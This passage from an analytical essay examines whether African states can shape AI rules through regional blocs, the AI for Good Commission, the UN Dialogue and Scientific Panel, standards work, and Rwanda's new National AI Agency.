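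Regional blocs may be able to agree sooner than the whole continent. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the bloc's ministers had a draft regional AI strategy before them in November 2026. The bloc includes Rwanda and Kenya, as well as DR Congo and Tanzania, which are not on the declaration's list of signatories. A common approval system there would cover several of the hypothetical firm's ten markets. If other blocs wrote different rules, however, Africa would have a handful of incompatible systems instead of a single one, though that would still be better than having 55.

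Governments also want AI investment for themselves. Cassava Technologies, an African company, is building what it presents as the continent's first AI data centre in South Africa, with others to follow in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Uganda plans to host a project whose backers also call it Africa's first AI factory. Foreign governments and companies can exploit this competition. A country that loosens its data rules to win a data centre keeps the benefit for itself but weakens the bargaining power of all African countries. Research ICT Africa warns against such "selective incentives", and neither the declaration nor the AU strategy gives anyone the power to stop a government from accepting them.

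### Whether unity would favour richer states

Okolo, who attended the Kigali summit, worries that efforts to make Africa a "major AI player" may deepen inequality within the continent. She points to wars, violence in the Sahel and several governments leaving the West African bloc ECOWAS. She argues that with the continent so divided, a common push for AI could benefit larger countries with money to spend on it and leave smaller and poorer ones further behind.

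Investment so far fits her concern. Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt, all on Cassava's list, received more than 83% of funding for African AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025, according to Cape Argus. The figure covers only one quarter, and investors chose these countries without any continental plan, so it shows how unequal funding already is but not that joint action would make it worse.

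The best reply comes partly from Okolo herself. In a paper three months earlier, she, Wiaterek and Abungu argued that countries should pool scarce experts through the Council, which could provide safeguards for all its members "regardless of their AI development stage". A country with no one able to test an AI model would gain more from a shared team than Nigeria or South Africa would. Common rules could likewise help the smallest markets, since the X-ray firm would no longer have a reason to skip them.

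This reply is convincing for rules and expertise, which every country can use at the same time. It is weaker for industry, because each data centre is in only one country and engineers tend to move to where the jobs are. A common market might speed up this concentration, as firms in Lagos or Nairobi could serve small countries without opening offices in them. The signatories in Kigali promised compute for "all regions of the continent", but not a minimum share for poorer states. If the Africa AI Fund is ever set up, its rules could include such a share.

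### Kagame's standing to speak for Africa

The EU spoke with one voice at the UN Dialogue in July 2026, where a single European Commission official spoke for the EU and all its member states, according to EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The EU already had a common AI law. African governments can still agree on a position for a particular meeting without such a law, and this is probably the most achievable form of unity for them. The UN Economic Commission for Africa (ECA) held a consultation before the UN Dialogue to help form the continent's "collective voice". The consultation produced an Addis Ababa declaration on AI governance, according to ECA's *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa*.

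It is less clear who would present such a position. Kagame has no mandate from the AU to negotiate on AI for the continent, and his platform, Smart Africa, has fewer member states than the AU. The AU has appointed Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as its champion for AI and digital health, according to Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union*. Ethiopia also chaired a ministerial meeting on AI at the AU's Peace and Security Council in April 2026, according to ENA's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (2026).

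Rwanda's conflict with DR Congo may weaken Kagame's position further. Okolo, who attended the Kigali summit, noticed that many prominent funders were absent, especially European and North American development agencies, and she attributes this to the conflict. She does not cite any agency's explanation, though, and shrinking aid budgets could also have kept some funders away. She also saw few AU staff apart from Youssouf and the infrastructure commissioner. DR Congo did not sign the declaration, but Tanzania is missing from the list of signatories too, so the conflict need not be the reason.

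## Whether seats in UN-backed bodies give Africa influence over the rules

Kagame has no mandate to negotiate on AI for the AU, but on the AI for Good Commission he sits beside an AU commissioner and ministers from three other African countries. The commission is the best current test of whether seats in UN-backed bodies bring influence. Its members can only persuade, so they would influence the rules if, for example, a company changed how it tests its models because of them or a government copied one of their recommendations into law.

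### The commission's mandate and members

The commissioners meet once a year at ITU's AI for Good summit. According to the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission*, they will issue "calls to action", each combining a short statement of priorities with specific initiatives. Their three focus areas are "access", "impact" and "trust". Access covers infrastructure and skills, with particular attention to developing countries, and impact covers the use of AI on global problems. Only trust comes close to rules, since it includes examining how much intervention responsible AI development needs and who should intervene. The commission's *Strategic Overview* adds the concentration of compute and data, a subject of obvious interest to Africa.

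ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists 44 founding members, most of them from business. Munga puts the number at 40.

| Affiliation | Members | African members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investment firms | 27 | 1 (the telecoms group MTN) |
| National governments | 8 | 4 (Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo) |
| UN agencies and the World Trade Organization | 5 | 0 |
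| Non-profit and industry bodies | 3 | 0 |
| African Union | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 44 | 6 |

*Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026) gives a higher number. The count reaches eight if one adds Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the Nigerian head of the World Trade Organization, and Khaled El-Enany, the Egyptian head of UNESCO. Both answer to the member states of global organisations, so six is the better count of people who can speak for African governments or firms. Those six hold 14% of the seats. However, Africa has half of the seats held by national governments, and Munga points out that it has the largest group of policymakers on the commission.

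The technology executives include Andy Jassy of Amazon, Jack Clark of Anthropic, James Manyika of Google, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI and Meta have nobody on the founding list. The American and Chinese governments are also absent, as Stokel-Walker notes in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026). African ministers can therefore talk directly to several leading AI companies there, but not to the two governments with the most power over such companies.

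Civil society groups have complained about their own absence. More than 45 organisations and experts signed a letter asking ITU for strong representation of civil society and academia, according to ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026). The AI for Good Global Commission has published two descriptions of itself, only one of which names civil society among the groups it brings together. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that organisations working with vulnerable people hear soonest from the people AI affects. African ministers may know their countries' priorities well, but a minister who has bought an AI system has less reason than an independent group to publicise the system's failures.

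### Conversation and practical outcomes

"This is not a rulemaking body," co-chair Benioff said at the commission's launch on 8 July 2026, according to KT Press. "This is a conversation." Kagame, also a co-chair, said the objective "isn't just to have a conversation" and asked for "tangible and practical outcomes" from whatever the members agreed to do, according to PaulKagame.rw.

The two men do not disagree about rules. Kagame did not ask for the power to make them, and a new data centre or an AI tool that works in rural clinics would count as a practical outcome. Benioff also wanted some action, and told Axios (*UN launches "AI for Good" commission*) that the first meeting would look for areas where the members could act together, including infrastructure, health, education and safety. But the commission will have failed by Kagame's standard if its members hold useful discussions every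 July and nothing follows.

Little has followed so far. The commissioners called for urgent action on trust, equitable access and practical uses of AI at their first meeting, ITU reported, but ITU's account of the week includes no commitment from them that has a sum of money or a deadline. The AI for Good Global Commission has announced on its home page that more commissioners will join, but the page has no report or call to action. This is weak evidence of failure, because the commission meets once a year and has met only once.

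### What African members could do with their seats

The case that these seats give Africa influence starts from doubt that binding treaties are achievable. According to Stokel-Walker, Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy head, said at the Geneva summit that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the present political climate. In his view, that leaves national laws with effects abroad and company policies that apply to users everywhere. If he is right, the developer's own policies may be the rules that matter most for someone in Kampala who uses an American chatbot, and some of the people who can change such policies are on the commission.

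An example in *Together for AI for Good*, Bogdan-Martin's (2026) keynote as head of ITU, shows what African members might ask for. A pregnant woman who asks a popular chatbot about swollen legs in English would probably get a warning about pre-eclampsia, a complication that kills more than 70,000 mothers a year. If she asks in Kiswahili, she might get a different answer, or be told not to worry, because AI systems often perform worse in languages with less training data. Before the next annual meeting, the six African members could agree to ask AI companies to test health answers in the main African languages before releasing a model, and to publish the results. As co-chair, Kagame would be well placed to put the request on the agenda. A company that accepted it would be changing one of its own rules without a vote or treaty.

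Munga sees such coordination among African members as the main opportunity the commission offers Africa. She suggests they start from the AU strategy and the Africa Declaration, which already set out African priorities. She also thinks the many companies on the commission could help raise private money for AI in developing regions, partly by combining it with public funds that take on some of the risk. She wants the commission to promote standards and to turn the UN Scientific Panel's findings into practical responses.

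This all depends on voluntary cooperation. Companies can decline a request or accept it and do little, and African members may have different priorities from one another, since their countries compete for investment from some of the same firms. According to Axios, the commission is most likely to succeed in extending AI to people who are offline. Companies can easily support that goal because it brings them customers. African members would need more influence to get companies to accept costly testing or give outsiders access to their models.

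### The Broadband Commission's record

Munga bases her caution on the Broadband Commission, which Kagame co-chaired for fifteen years. The commission issued many recommendations and helped start Giga, a project of ITU and the UN children's agency UNICEF to connect schools to the internet. But it missed several of its more ambitious targets, including getting everyone online, which is still far off. About 2.2 billion people remain offline, and only 36% of Africans use the internet, according to ITU figures Munga cites. She concludes that advocacy doesn't always lead to the results advocates want.

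Kagame believes the Broadband Commission "actually delivered results". According to KT Press, his reasons are that connectivity in Africa has expanded significantly over the past decade and that people across the continent have gained access to more services.

Both accounts of connectivity can be true, because internet use can grow a great deal and still fall short of a universal target. The accounts differ on how much the commission contributed. Mobile operators were building networks in Africa anyway, and phones were becoming cheaper, so the growth Kagame cites doesn't show that the commission caused it. No advisory body could have connected everyone by persuasion, so the missed target isn't evidence that the commission was useless.

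Comparing countries would give better evidence. Kagame's view would gain support if governments that adopted the commission's recommendations early saw faster growth in internet use than otherwise similar countries. Munga's caution would look justified if most governments ignored the recommendations, or followed them without visible benefit. Giga is easier to judge, because one can count the schools it has connected and check whether anyone else had planned to pay for those connections.

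Researchers can collect this evidence on the AI for Good Commission from the start. For health answers in Kiswahili, they would need a company's testing policy from before the request, a record of who asked for the change, the revised policy and the test results a year later. If the company had already planned the change, the commission would deserve little credit. Evidence about access would not show whether Africa had influenced the rules, because connecting a thousand clinics would meet Kagame's demand for practical outcomes even if African governments had no say over the AI systems in them.

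### The first session of the UN Dialogue

Every African government has a seat by right in the UN Dialogue. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

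Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China (G77), to which most African states belong. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the group called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and made four requests. These overlap a good deal with the four areas of "emerging convergence" in the co-chairs' summary, as presented in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

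| G77 request | What the co-chairs recorded |
|---|---|
| Make capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation | Countries need to build capacity and not only gain access to AI |
| Put voluntary ways of financing it into operation | Sustained investment is essential, but no fund or sum |
| Use the UN Dialogue to connect policy discussion with practical help | The UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" |
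| Make UN bodies on AI reinforce one another | Existing initiatives should be more coherent and complement one another |

The co-chairs also recorded converging views on human rights, protecting children and making different countries' approaches interoperable. Developing countries evidently got their account of the problem into the summary, but no funding or commitment to provide it. Governments had not negotiated the text.

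The G77 asked for few rules and proposed no specific obligations for AI developers. It endorsed transparency, accountability, human oversight and safeguards against bias, and insisted that poorer countries need concrete support to put these principles into practice. It also asked for "policy space", meaning freedom for each government to choose its own measures. It will consider the session a success if more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing and technology. The UN Dialogue's small effect on rules therefore partly reflects what its largest group of developing countries asked for. The G77's position isn't purely African, though, because China, which has a large AI industry to protect, joins its statements.

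Other organisations were more specific about dependence and power. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warned that developing countries could become dependent on foreign AI systems, including some that companies had trained on those countries' own data. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* asked for a global fund for compute in poorer countries, commitments from technology companies, and sessions in places that Africans can easily reach. The G77 had already asked in April for help with delegates' travel, and the next session will be in New York.

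UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. His target, according to the Daily Tribune (2026), is $3 billion, one-twentieth of what the signatories in Kigali wanted for Africa alone.

At the Geneva summit, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the UN General Assembly, how the UN could give the Global South real power over AI's rules instead of "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible", Stokel-Walker reports. When every government has an equal seat, it is hard to decide anything that a powerful government opposes.

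### African members of the UN Scientific Panel

UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* lists eight of the UN Scientific Panel's 40 members under African countries: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. That is 20% of the panel, which is more than Africa's share of the AI for Good Commission but less than its 28% share of UN member states. The UN chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates.

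Panel members do not always work in the country the UN lists them under. Rita Orji, listed under Nigeria, is a professor at Dalhousie University in Canada, and *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN's new expert panel*, published by Canada's development research agency, IDRC, counts her as Canadian. IDRC also names three members who lead AI laboratories at African public universities: Tegawendé Bissyandé in Burkina Faso, Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende in Uganda and Vukosi Marivate in South Africa. All three laboratories belong to a programme that IDRC runs with the British foreign ministry. Bissyandé is also chief scientist at a research centre in Luxembourg.

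These members serve as individuals and can't bargain for their governments. They have influence by choosing which evidence the panel takes seriously. Marivate's laboratory works on African languages, for example, and he could press the panel to treat poor performance in those languages as a safety problem as well as an inconvenience. The effect may be slow, but it doesn't depend on the goodwill of companies. The panel's preliminary report already helped the G77, which cited its findings on the concentration of compute, data and expertise as scientific support for concerns developing countries had raised before.

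### Whether influence needs capability

Africa has very little of the equipment behind AI, including less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity by Munga's figure. Electricity is a more basic constraint, since only 53% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have access to it, by a World Bank estimate she cites. Two coalitions of civil society groups say American and Chinese companies control over 90% of AI data centre capacity, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. Munga's figure counts capacity by location, so a data centre that an American company built in Nairobi would raise Africa's share without giving Africans control of it.

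Technical standards provide the best evidence that capability matters. In March 2025 ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. A state-backed Chinese institute leads work to turn it into a testing system, Stokel-Walker reports, and a new ITU group on AI in robots and other machines also has Chinese leadership. Whoever writes a benchmark helps decide what counts as a good or safe model. If nobody in the group asks for tests in Hausa or Amharic, a model can pass without being tested in either language. African governments belong to ITU and can send experts to these groups, but they need engineers who can run the tests, draft text and attend for years. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs ITU's cybersecurity standards group, credits China's position to planning and organisation.

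A country can have other kinds of influence without being a major AI producer. El Salvador's ambassador, for example, co-chaired the UN Dialogue and helped write the summary. A government can also regulate products that nobody in the country could have built, as most governments do with aircraft and medicines. It needs lawyers, inspectors and people who can test AI systems, but hiring them costs far less than training a leading model.

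Prime Minister Nsengiyumva's three tests for AI sovereignty, as Whitehead reports them, concern participation in the AI economy. They are a reasonable way to judge who earns money from AI, but a less reliable guide to who influences the rules. A government's domestic market gives it some power if losing those customers would hurt suppliers. Rwanda has about 14 million people and low incomes, so it has little of this power alone and more to gain than larger countries from acting with its neighbours or building expertise that others want.

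### Rwanda as customer and rule-maker

Rwanda is setting up an institution that could build this expertise. The cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency in June 2026, and on 27 October Kagame appointed three senior officials to run its operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships, according to allAfrica. The new head of operations, Olivier Twagirayezu, previously directed the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, an existing government programme. Before that, he spent five years at Smart Africa, so he could help connect Rwanda's work with the continental effort.

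The agency's mandate covers AI ethics and safety, industry development, commercialisation and international partnerships, so its staff will help both to attract foreign AI companies and to judge whether those companies' products are safe. These tasks can conflict, because an official who has spent a year persuading a company to invest may not want a colleague to publish poor test results for its model. The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power, and in the 1970s Congress split up an agency that both promoted and regulated the industry. Rwanda could keep both tasks in one agency and still give its safety staff the right to publish their findings, or leave the final decision to a separate regulator.

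Governments that depend on foreign suppliers can still set conditions for them. Before signing an agreement, a health ministry can demand the results of tests on local patients, the right to audit the system, control over patient data and notice before the supplier changes the model. The ministry's bargaining position is strongest then. Once hundreds of clinics rely on the system, it can't credibly threaten to leave unless it has kept its data in a form a competitor can use and has staff who know how to switch.

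Kagame sits on the commission with executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell much of the computing power and software he wants Africa to have. The executives have a reason to listen to a president who may bring them customers, but he has a reason not to press them too hard, because any of their companies could build its next data centre in another country. African governments would reduce that risk if they agreed on minimum contract terms before negotiating with the companies, because a company would then face the same minimum terms in Nairobi and Lagos as in Kigali.
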